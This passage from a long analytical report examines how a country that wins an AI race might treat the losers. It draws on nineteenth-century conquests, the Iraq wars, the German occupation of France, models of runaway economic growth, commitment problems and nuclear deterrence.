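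Some of the council's evidence suggests that the gap in AI is smaller than the nineteenth-century gap in weapons. Seven countries had a model in the world's top 200, and the best model from Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the best American one by only 11 months. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024, though low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent.

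The council deliberately left out the case that matters most here, AI that could do all human work, though it cited the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that such AI would make the economy grow by 45 per cent a year or more. If one country grows one percentage point faster than another for a century, it ends up 2.7 times as large relative to its rival as it was at the start. If it grows at 45 per cent and its rival at 3 per cent, this takes about three years. Nineteenth-century governments had decades to notice that they were falling behind, and most still reacted too late.

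### How Japan, Siam and Ethiopia stayed independent

**Japan** signed unequal treaties too, after American warships arrived in 1853. It already had the advantages of a well-organised state and a high rate of literacy. A new government took power in 1868, hired thousands of foreign experts, introduced conscription and bought or copied Western ships, guns and factories. Japan ended foreign courts on its soil in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. It also defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and used its new power to colonise Taiwan and Korea.

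**Siam** gave up some of its land to save the rest. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and from 1893 to 1909 it ceded what is now Laos, western Cambodia and four Malay states. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central river basin alone because neither wanted the other to have it. Fazal found that buffer states are usually more likely than others to lose their independence, so Siam needed luck as well as skill. Its kings also reformed the army and the administration, which gave Europeans fewer excuses to intervene.

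**Ethiopia**'s emperor, Menelik II, bought modern rifles and cannons from several European countries, including Italy, and in 1896 his army of about 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of about 17,000 at Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence but kept Eritrea. The imported weapons protected Ethiopia for forty years, until Italy came back with aircraft and mustard gas, which Ethiopia had no means to match. Italy then occupied the country until British and Ethiopian forces drove it out in 1941.

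### Iraq after 1991

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness uses the Gulf War as its main example of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and months to dig in, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the victory to guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

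Technology may not fully explain the coalition's low losses. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the coalition's technology was so lethal because the Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as failing to post guards ahead of their positions or to hide their tanks properly. He thinks a more skilful army with the same equipment would still have lost, but would have inflicted much heavier losses on the coalition.

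Aschenbrenner's account of the Gulf War covers only the fighting. Saddam Hussein's government survived and kept almost all of Iraq's territory, because the coalition had fought to free Kuwait and feared that Iraq would break up. Within weeks his army crushed uprisings in the south and north and killed tens of thousands of people. But Iraq lost control of much of its airspace and of the Kurdish north. UN inspectors dismantled its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and Iraq eventually paid about 52 billion dollars in compensation, mostly to Kuwait.

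The UN also kept a trade embargo on Iraq until 2003. Output fell by more than half in 1991, partly because of bombing, and malnutrition rose. According to a survey that UNICEF carried out with the Iraqi government and published in 1999, the death rate of children under five in most of the country had risen from 56 to 131 per 1,000 births. The famous claim that sanctions had killed half a million children was based on this survey.

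That claim was wrong. Several large surveys after 2003 put the rate in the late 1990s at about 40 per 1,000 and found no lasting rise after 1990. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the earlier data. Sanctions still made most Iraqis much poorer for over a decade, and the corrected figures don't cover adults.

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, overthrew the government in three weeks and disbanded the army. Iraqis elected their own parliament in 2005, and American troops left in 2011, though some came back in 2014 to fight Islamic State. The group Iraq Body Count documented roughly 120,000 violent civilian deaths by the end of 2011, and a household survey published in 2013 estimated almost half a million deaths from all causes linked to the war. Iraqis killed many of these people in the civil conflict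 that followed the collapse of the state.

Iraq was at least as badly outmatched in 2003 as in 1991, but the American government now aimed to overthrow Saddam Hussein, whom it had left in power the first time. A lead like the one Aschenbrenner describes would let the winner choose either outcome, and the loser couldn't tell from the size of the lead which to expect.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

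In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran for 12 days, and the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. Iran lost senior commanders, much of its air defence and about a thousand people, but no territory. Israel and the United States attacked again in late February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by blocking most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which pushed up oil prices around the world. When a ceasefire began in April, the Islamic Republic was still in power, with Khamenei's son Mojtaba as its leader.

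Venezuela was less able to retaliate. In January 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. His vice-president took over, and the ruling party, the army and most officials stayed in place. The country remained formally independent, but the United States took control of its oil sales, its main source of income.

Gaza fared far worse than either. Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023. By the end of 2025, the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed, around 3 per cent of the population. The count doesn't separate fighters from civilians. After the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops still held about half the territory.

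### Why some losers fared so much worse

A wider gap in weapons doesn't reliably mean worse treatment. Iraq in 1991 was about as helpless in battle as the Sudanese at Omdurman, but Iraq kept its government, while the Sudanese came under foreign rule. Germany had no great technological lead over Poland in 1939, yet the German occupation killed between 5 and 6 million Polish citizens, about half of them Jews. The gap determines whether the weaker side can refuse the winner's demands, and if it can't, its treatment depends on what the winner wants.

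The treatment of conquered peoples seems to have depended most on whether the conquerors wanted their land. Settlers in Australia, California and much of North America wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it. Native populations there fell by around 80 or 90 per cent within about a century or less. Disease caused much of the decline, but so did massacres and the loss of hunting grounds. In India, and in Mexico after the first epidemics, the conquerors lived off the people's taxes and labour. They exploited the people, sometimes to death, but had a reason to keep most of them alive.

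Doctrine made things worse where it permitted killing or removing people. Trotha justified his order by describing a race war, and the Nazi leadership planned to starve or expel tens of millions of Slavs to make room for Germans. A more humane doctrine gave little protection by itself. The Spanish crown declared Indians free subjects with souls to save and passed laws against abusing them, yet its officials ran the *mita* forced-labor system.

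The effect of the period is harder to judge, because it isn't clear how much of the improvement since 1945 comes from better norms and how much from few powers wanting land for settlers. Conquest of whole states has been rare since then, and no outside power has tried to empty Iraq, Iran or Venezuela of its people. But where land is in dispute, as in Gaza and Ukraine, the treatment of peoples looks more like that of earlier periods.

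Countries were best protected when they could copy the winner's technology, as Japan did, but copying took time and willing sellers. Japan had 42 years between the arrival of the American warships and its victory over China, and Britain, France, Germany and the United States competed to supply it. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, a country that fell behind in superintelligence would have perhaps one to three years, and it would have to buy or steal the technology from a rival with strong reasons to guard it.

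## Would an AI winner still gain from the loser's work, trade and consent?

Past winners often had economic reasons to hold back. Ruling people against their will was expensive, and the winner could profit from a defeated country's workers, factories and trade. Advanced AI would probably weaken these reasons in the long run, although foreign workers and factories might become more valuable for the first few years. A winner made very rich by AI could easily afford to support the loser, but might gain nothing by doing so.

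### The cost of ruling a hostile population

In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) judged 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars by whether the occupier achieved enough to justify the cost. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed. Six of the successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, and the other was the Allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat.

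An occupier needs years to change a country, but the longer it stays, the more the population resents it and the more its voters want it to leave. Occupations did best when people needed help to rebuild, shared an enemy with the occupier and believed it would go home. Five of the seven occupations in which people wanted help succeeded, while 11 of the 13 in which they didn't need it failed. Edelstein later extended the study to 26 cases in a book. The Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards* summarises the book's conclusion as the paradox that success requires a large commitment, which can also provoke a nationalist reaction.

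Installing a friendly government and leaving often goes wrong too, even though it looks cheaper. The political scientist Alexander Downes collected about 120 cases since 1816 in which a foreign power overthrew a country's leader. Roughly a third were followed by civil war within ten years, and on average relations between the two countries did not improve. Downes concludes that regime change itself made civil war more likely, although countries that attract intervention are often unstable to begin with.

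Edelstein's figures cover occupiers who meant to leave. He excluded colonies, annexations, Germany's wartime rule in France and Soviet control of eastern Europe. We can therefore infer little from the high failure rate about a winner that is willing to stay for good or to kill anyone who resists.

Much of the cost of ruling a country comes from the people needed to do it. The United States sent about 450,000 troops to occupy Japan in 1945, or roughly six for every 1,000 inhabitants, even though the Japanese hardly resisted. At the same ratio, occupying China today would take almost 9 million soldiers, nearly seven times the active American military. Surveillance used to need many people too. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers, together about one for every 60 citizens.

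AI could let far fewer people monitor messages and cameras, and armed robots could eventually replace most soldiers. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition software after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. But human police still made the arrests, and those governments were ruling their own people; nobody has tried to occupy a foreign country mainly with machines.

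If an occupation were easier to maintain, some lives might be saved, since an occupier that can find every hidden weapon has less reason to punish whole villages. But it would also remove the main reason occupiers have gone home, which is that staying was hard. A promise to withdraw would then be harder to believe.

### What conquerors have extracted

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) examined Germany's conquests in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet rule in eastern Europe. He found that ruthless conquerors could repress opposition and make industrial societies work for them. Modern economies made this easier, because they had more to take and gave conquerors more ways to pressure people. His findings contradicted the view of many scholars that nationalism had made conquest unprofitable because people under occupation would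 strike, sabotage machines and work slowly.

Liberman left out the cost of winning the war and accepted that including it usually makes conquest unprofitable. That cost protected many countries in the past. A decisive AI winner might be able to conquer a country at little cost, and then the profits from exploiting it would matter much more.

France is the best-measured case. After its victory in 1940, Germany demanded 20 million marks a day in "occupation costs", far more than its troops there cost. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares the payments with French output. The occupation covered only part of 1940 and 1944.

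| Year | Payments in billions of francs | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 82 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 157 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 274 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total came to 111 per cent of France's output in 1939. After the First World War, the winners had seriously asked Germany for 50 billion marks, which the three economists put at 83 per cent of a year's output, and Germany defaulted on much of that. The figures exclude goods the Germans seized. Germany also set an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by at least half, so its soldiers and officials could buy French goods cheaply.

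Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments required a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for twenty years. Wage controls and the drafting of workers to Germany added to the burden. In the published version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), they describe their estimates as lower bounds.

Germany extracted all this cheaply because French officials did most of the work. The collaborating government in Vichy raised 30 per cent of the money through taxes and 36 per cent through borrowing, and covered most of the rest by creating money. Its leaders thought a peaceful transfer was a lesser evil than violent seizure. The three economists concluded that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact" (quoted in the Wilson Quarterly, 2008). Germany had a reason to leave a French government in place, if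 only to collect the money.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that conquest pays as reliably as Liberman thinks. A conqueror can exploit only the countries it defeats and holds, and those tend to be the ones that resist least. Britain might have been much harder to exploit than France if Germany had conquered it. Brooks also cites estimates that the Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, and that subsidies to eastern Europe were still 17 billion dollars a year in 1988.

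Brooks argues that conquering the most advanced economies brings less gain than it used to, because companies now spread production over many countries and rely more on knowledge. An army that captured a chip factory, for example, would still need foreign machines, materials and software, and engineers willing to run it. AI could restore some of these gains if it could run the factory without the engineers.

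### When nobody needs the loser's workers

France was worth exploiting because French people could mine coal, grow food and build lorries. If AI could do all of that work more cheaply, a conqueror would gain very little from forcing them to do it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, represents this case with a simple sum:

effective labour = human workers + (AI workers × their productivity relative to a human)

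If the winner's machines did the work of 10 billion people, conquering a country with 100 million workers would add 1 per cent to the winner's labour force. With ten times as many machines, the same conquest would add 0.1 per cent.

People whose work has no value are safe from forced labour, but they may be less safe in other ways. If a winner wanted the loser's minerals, or its land for power stations and data centres, but not its workers, it would have much the same interests as the settlers who drove out or killed native peoples in Australia and North America.

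A lot would depend on how much inhabited land the winner wanted. AI and robots might let it build in deserts, at sea or eventually in space. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a winner that could use the rest would have little need for anyone's farmland. But in the early years it would probably want places that already had ports, roads and power lines, and people live in most of those.

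### Outgrowing everyone without attacking anyone

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country could also come to dominate the world economy without conquering anyone. He calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got larger. He illustrates this with the equation

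Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large also grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output, everyone else has 40 per cent, and k is 0.001.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
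| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The leader pulls away even though both sides follow the same rule. The equation gives infinite output before year 17, so it can't hold for long, and real growth would run into physical limits. In this example, the people left behind are almost three times as rich as when they started.

To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would bring the United States to about 70 per cent. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from one-third to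 eight-thirds, the American share would be 73 per cent.

Britain is a weaker precedent than this suggests. On Maddison's estimates, its share of world output took from about 1500 to 1870 to grow eightfold, and even then was only about 9 per cent. Britain led the world in manufacturing, but on Bairoch's figures its share never reached a quarter. Britain then lost ground as the United States and Germany industrialised.

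The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so a trading bloc could try the same strategy. No country can make everything it needs, and Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But a leader whose economy was doubling every year would recover in less than two years, and it could avoid the shock by withdrawing from trade gradually.

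Davidson thinks diffusion is the most serious obstacle to outgrowing the world. The leader has to invent each new technology, but others can copy it. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling many of their best products abroad, although this would make the country poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese competitors. He thinks such restrictions might come about if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. A country that outgrew the world in this way would be deliberately holding others back, even if it never used force.

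Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who wrote about Cortés and Pizarro, replied to Davidson that copying might be too slow to matter. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the old pace. Human engineers abroad who took a year to copy a machine would finish long after it was obsolete. Davidson answered that copying would speed up too if other countries had good AI of their own or could rent the leader's. They disagree mainly about whether other countries would get comparable AI in time.

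### How long an early lead would last

Sytsma modelled how a lead of a few months could fade or grow. A leader can have better AI, wider use of it, or more chips and data centres. Followers copy and invest, which tends to close these gaps. But using AI widely provides experience that improves it, better AI is worth using more widely, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

If hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't directly speed up its own improvement, a lead grows when

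b × r > c × d

Here b is how strongly wider use improves quality, r is how strongly better quality increases use, and c and d are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. In one of Sytsma's examples, c and d are both 0.25 a year, b is 0.05 and r is 0.1. The product of b and r is 0.005, far below 0.0625, the product of c and d, so the lead fades. In another example, c and d are both 0.2, and b and r are both 0.9. The product of b and r is 0.81, far above 0.04, so the lead grows even though AI isn't improving itself.

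Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations under widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth of them the model was stable, meaning that the gap tended to close. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that gap, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten. In the remaining simulations, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A three-month head start produced the hundredfold gap in 39 to 46 per cent of simulations.

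These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma let the rate at which the technology gap closes or widens by itself vary evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assume from the start that a technological lead grows by itself. Those simulations produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The results therefore depend mostly on whether AI can speed up its own development faster than others can copy it, the same question on which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree.

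The model also suggests that a follower would have to act early. In Sytsma's tests, the follower tried to slow the leader's research and access to hardware once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it.

Sytsma does not claim that a richer country could coerce a poorer one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised this issue with Davidson, noting that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but that nuclear weapons stop the United States from dominating either. Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological one, which might eventually let the leader disarm a nuclear rival. If he is right, a nuclear-armed loser would be safe for some years after falling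 behind, but not indefinitely.

### Factories on foreign soil

Trade gives a winner a reason to want other countries to prosper, and this reason might be strongest just after AGI arrives. AI could then do mental work very cheaply, but somebody would still have to build things, and most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American AI companies to sell their services to factories in countries such as Germany. If several AI companies competed, German firms might keep most of the profit. The new robots would also be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

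Kokotajlo compared this with colonialism. Europeans built mines, plantations and railways in Africa, India and the Americas, often after starting with peaceful trade, but local people didn't end up in control. Davidson found the analogy disturbing, but answered that Germany could tax whatever companies produced on its soil. Kokotajlo accepted that such a tax would bring in a substantial share of the profits if the leading country allowed it.

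Nineteenth-century history suggests that a country's right to set its own taxes matters more than where the factories are. India and China couldn't use tariffs to protect their industries. Japan had also lost control of its tariffs, but it kept its own government, industrialised and regained that control. A loser can grow rich by trading with a winner, but only if it has enough autonomy to claim its share.

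### What a loser could still sell

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that countries without leading AI models should specialise in things that the leaders need and can't easily replace. One example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Davidson thinks ASML could bargain hard with an AI company that was six months ahead, because it could wait and sell to the next one instead. Kokotajlo thinks the AI company could steal ASML's data, hire its staff, buy from its suppliers or take it over. Davidson doubts this, since ASML keeps its secrets offline and in its employees' heads, and recreating its factories using its suppliers would take many months. Even if Davidson is right, ASML's bargaining power might last only until a superintelligence found another way to make chips.

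Economists usually argue that a country will always have something to sell, because even if another country is better at everything, both gain if each specialises in what it does relatively well. This guarantees some worthwhile trade, but not a living wage. If a machine can do a day's work for one dollar, nobody will pay a person more than a dollar for the same work, and a worker who needs five dollars a day for food can't live on that.

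Land, minerals and energy would keep their value for longer, because AI can't copy them. People may also keep paying extra for things made or performed by other people. But a country that lives off its minerals needs to keep control of them. A valuable resource gives a winner a reason to trade, or to take the resource if that is cheaper than buying it. Venezuela still has its oil, but since January 2026 the United States has controlled the sales.

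### Generosity at almost no cost

A winner made enormously rich by AI could be generous without noticing the expense. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI and nanotechnology, argues that people should find it easier to share when there is about to be far more to share. Suppose world output grows a thousandfold and the winner values each doubling of its own wealth equally. The growth is worth almost ten doublings. Taking everything instead of leaving 1 per cent to others would add only about a seventieth of a doubling, while that 1 per cent would be ten times as large as the whole world economy today.

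Drexler's argument is most persuasive before anyone has won, when a country that tries to take everything risks losing everything in a war for very little gain. Once one side has a decisive advantage, greed carries little risk. The winner would still give up little by sharing, but it would need some other motive to do it.

People don't necessarily give away a larger share of their income as they get richer. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in foreign aid. They gave about a third of 1 per cent that year and about the same share in 2024, although average incomes had more than doubled. But if world output grew a thousandfold, a third of 1 per cent of it would be more than three times today's total. Even a winner no more generous than today's rich countries could therefore make the loser's people much better off than they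 are now, provided it didn't first take their land or leave them without an income.

Letting the loser govern itself would be riskier for the winner than paying for its welfare. Food, medicine and a basic income wouldn't threaten the winner, but an independent army or AI programme might let the loser challenge it later. A winner could therefore support the loser's people while strictly limiting its weapons, computing power and choice of government. West Germany and Japan became rich under much milder limits, but the United States needed their help against the Soviet Union.

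## Would other powers, fear of decline or public opinion still restrain a winner?

Past winners often held back because they had something to fear, such as another rival, their own later decline or the loser's ability to hit back. A modest lead in AI would leave most of these fears in place, but a permanent lead would remove nearly all of them. Nuclear weapons might protect a loser for longer than anything else it has. A winner's voters, laws and moral beliefs could still restrain it however large or lasting its lead, though they have a mixed record of protecting foreigners.

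### Needing the loser against someone else

The United States softened its terms for Japan and Britain when it wanted help against the Soviet Union. Prussia had done something similar in 1866, after defeating Austria and several smaller German states. Its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, persuaded the king to take no Austrian land, partly because he wanted Austria to stay out of a future war with France, which it did in 1870. But Prussia annexed Hanover and three other states that had taken Austria's side, because it wanted their land and didn't need them as allies.

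If winners are generous out of goodwill, they should treat losers they have no use for about as well as useful ones, and the terms should stay generous after the common enemy has gone. If they are generous because they need the loser's help, the terms should change when the threat does. The treatment of Hanover and the timing of the reverse course in Japan both suggest that need is the better explanation.

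Other evidence suggests that goodwill may restrain a winner. In 1922 American relief workers fed about 10 million people a day in Soviet Russia, even though Washington refused to recognise its government. Some American officials, however, hoped the food would weaken communism. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States didn't impose harsher terms on Germany or Japan, but by then both were rich trading partners, so doing so would have been expensive.

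In a race between the United States and China, the loser would be the winner's main rival. A winner with a modest lead might still want the loser's help against Russia, India or some later challenger, but a decisive AI winner would face no challenger it needed help against. Shared dangers could partly replace a shared enemy as a reason for restraint. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that Washington and Beijing could work together to stop terrorists from making biological weapons with AI. The United States paid to secure Soviet warheads for a similar reason. This motive would also weaken if the winner's AI could police the world without help.

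### Expecting to decline

A winner may also hold back because it doesn't expect to stay on top. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes victory in a major war as a windfall of power. The winner can dominate the other states, leave them to their quarrels, or build an order that they will support. The third choice means accepting rules that limit the winner, but weaker states then cooperate willingly, and the rules may still benefit the winner after its lead has shrunk. Losers accept such an order because "their losses are limited and temporary".

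Ikenberry finds that leading states relied more on institutions after each great war from 1815 onwards. The victors over Napoleon admitted France to their regular meetings within three years. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed its security treaty with Japan.

Whether a leader gains from restraint can depend on how long it expects its lead to last. Suppose it could gain 90 units a year by dominating others, but only 20 a year once the others caught up and took revenge. If it shared power under agreed rules, it would gain 65 a year. Over 50 years, sharing would bring 3,250 units. Dominating would bring 2,400 if the lead lasted 20 years, but 3,800 if it lasted 40. In this example, the leader gains more by sharing only if it expects to lose its lead within about 32 years.

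Critics doubt that institutions restrain the strong even when a lead is temporary. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's work on restraint but is sceptical about "binding institutions" such as NATO. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval and over the objections of France and Germany, both NATO allies. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After Victory*, treats that war as one test of his earlier book's argument. The institutions didn't prevent the invasion, although they may have made it harder by leaving the United States with fewer partners.

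In Ikenberry's theory, a bigger lead makes a deal easier, because the leader has more to offer and weaker states have more to fear. But all the leads in his book were temporary. AI could produce a lead that was very large and permanent. The leader could then make a generous deal but would have no selfish reason to.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined in 2022 whether AI could make such a lead last. Past regimes changed because their leaders died and successors had different aims or disagreed about what the founders had meant. An AI could store an institution's goals in great detail, use error correction to keep the copy exact, and apply those goals to new disputes. They concluded that an institution with such an AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it controlled most of the world's economic and military power. They claimed only that this would be technically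 possible.

Doubt could still restrain a winner for a while. Its leaders might want to keep some goodwill in case a rival had a hidden AI project or their own systems failed. Lock-in, in which the winner makes its goals permanent, could also protect the loser if those goals included the loser's right to govern itself. The loser would have to secure that right before the winner settled its goals, because nobody could add it afterwards.

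### Why a promise might not be believed

Promises the leader makes in advance to treat the loser well often fail, for a reason James Fearon explained in 1995. Two states may both prefer a deal to a war, but if one of them is growing stronger, it will later be able to demand better terms. The weaker state knows this, so it may choose to fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Gorbachev faced a mild form of it in 1990, when he gave up his troops' position in Germany for assurances that he could not enforce.

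Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to AI. They imagine that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince a rival that it won't threaten its survival. In their model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if

cost of breaking the promise ≥ gain from subjugating the rival

AI could make the winner's gain so large that ordinary damage to its reputation would hardly matter. Making sacrifices now doesn't prove that the leading country has good intentions, because an aggressive one would make the same sacrifices to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Intentions can also change as new people take office or the same people get used to having more power.

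The rival has to weigh a war now against the risk of subjugation later. Suppose it rated the harm from war at 20 and the harm from subjugation at 100. It would then do better to attack first if it thought the chance of subjugation was above 20 per cent. If it saw a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it, the combined chance would be 12.5 per cent and it would hold back. If it became sure of the first two, the combined chance would rise to 50 per cent and attacking first would be the better choice. Patell and Guest therefore think that a promise could do a lot of good while the outcome is uncertain, but would be very hard to make credible once everyone knew who was going to win.

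Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja are more pessimistic, arguing in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also doubts that China would trust the United States, which has overthrown governments that challenged its core interests. But Delaney argues that the United States might choose not to fight China even when certain of winning, if the fight would divert resources from its own growth, end profitable trade or leave some risk to American cities.

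### Ways to make a promise binding

Patell and Guest discuss several ways to make a promise harder to break. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could build weapons that work only against an attacker, or only in certain places. It could also set up a system that would automatically shut down important American data centres if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a loose precedent. Under that deal, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them, and they returned in September 2025.

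These schemes have serious weaknesses. Chips worth 10 per cent of a country's yearly output would be worth only 0.1 per cent if output grew a hundredfold, so the deposit would have to keep growing. The country might recapture the chips, fool a defensive weapon into detecting an attack, or secretly build other weapons without the same limits. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

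AI itself might make a winner's promises more reliable. Developers write model specifications, which describe how their AI systems should behave, and train the systems to follow them. A specification could prohibit an AI from ever helping to overthrow a foreign government. It would also have to prohibit the AI from helping to build a successor without the same rule, or the winner could replace it.

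Nobody yet knows how to make an AI follow such a rule reliably, and outsiders would need a way to check that the winner had no secret AI without the rule. A ban on weapons work might not be enough, since ordinary research can also lead to weapons. A rule that no one can remove would also be a safety risk, because it would limit engineers' ability to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. If engineers solved these problems, a promise could be more dependable than any treaty in history, because it would no longer rely on the winner's future leaders wanting to keep it.

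### Could a loser with nuclear weapons still refuse?

A loser that can destroy the winner's cities doesn't need to rely on promises. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion and have helped it resist American pressure to give them up. Fearon argues that conflict between major powers used to be like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, but that between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more can accept a higher risk of nuclear war.

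To end this protection, the winner's AI would have to destroy nearly all of the loser's weapons before they could be fired, or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon doubts that it could do either with confidence. To destroy them first, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If a country had 300 launchers and an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying all of them would be only about 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent it would be about 74 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city.

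The loser could also make the attacker's task harder. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and send orders using printed random codes. Fearon mentions a suggestion that China could hide missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, far from any American ship. If a missile shield became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's territory in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. These measures might restore deterrence, but they would make accidents and unauthorised launches more likely.

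The calculation above assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently. A cyberattack that disabled the whole command system would break that assumption, so isolating the system is very important. Fearon also accepts that AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat any countermeasure, though he considers this fanciful. His argument is strongest for the first years after a country falls behind, when it can still foresee most of the methods an attacker might use. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's remark that a superintelligence would have powers once ascribed to gods, and they compare humans guessing at its methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a reason to distrust anyone who is certain that a nuclear power can't be disarmed, though it doesn't show that disarming one is possible.

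Nuclear weapons protect a government much better than they protect its people's welfare. North Korea has kept its independence while many of its people have gone hungry. Nuclear weapons also would not stop a winner from refusing to trade, keeping new medicines to itself or growing its economy to a thousand times the size of the loser's. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on an ally that might also be losing.

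### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

A country that is falling behind could also try to stop its rival from gaining a decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction". They expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They argue that no state would attempt to dominate this way because it would expect to be sabotaged.

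*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, disputes this, and Mazarr's later essay restates its main objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. There is no clear point at which to strike, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a mistake could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe.

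Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out serious sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plan can be likely to fail even if each step is more likely than not to work.

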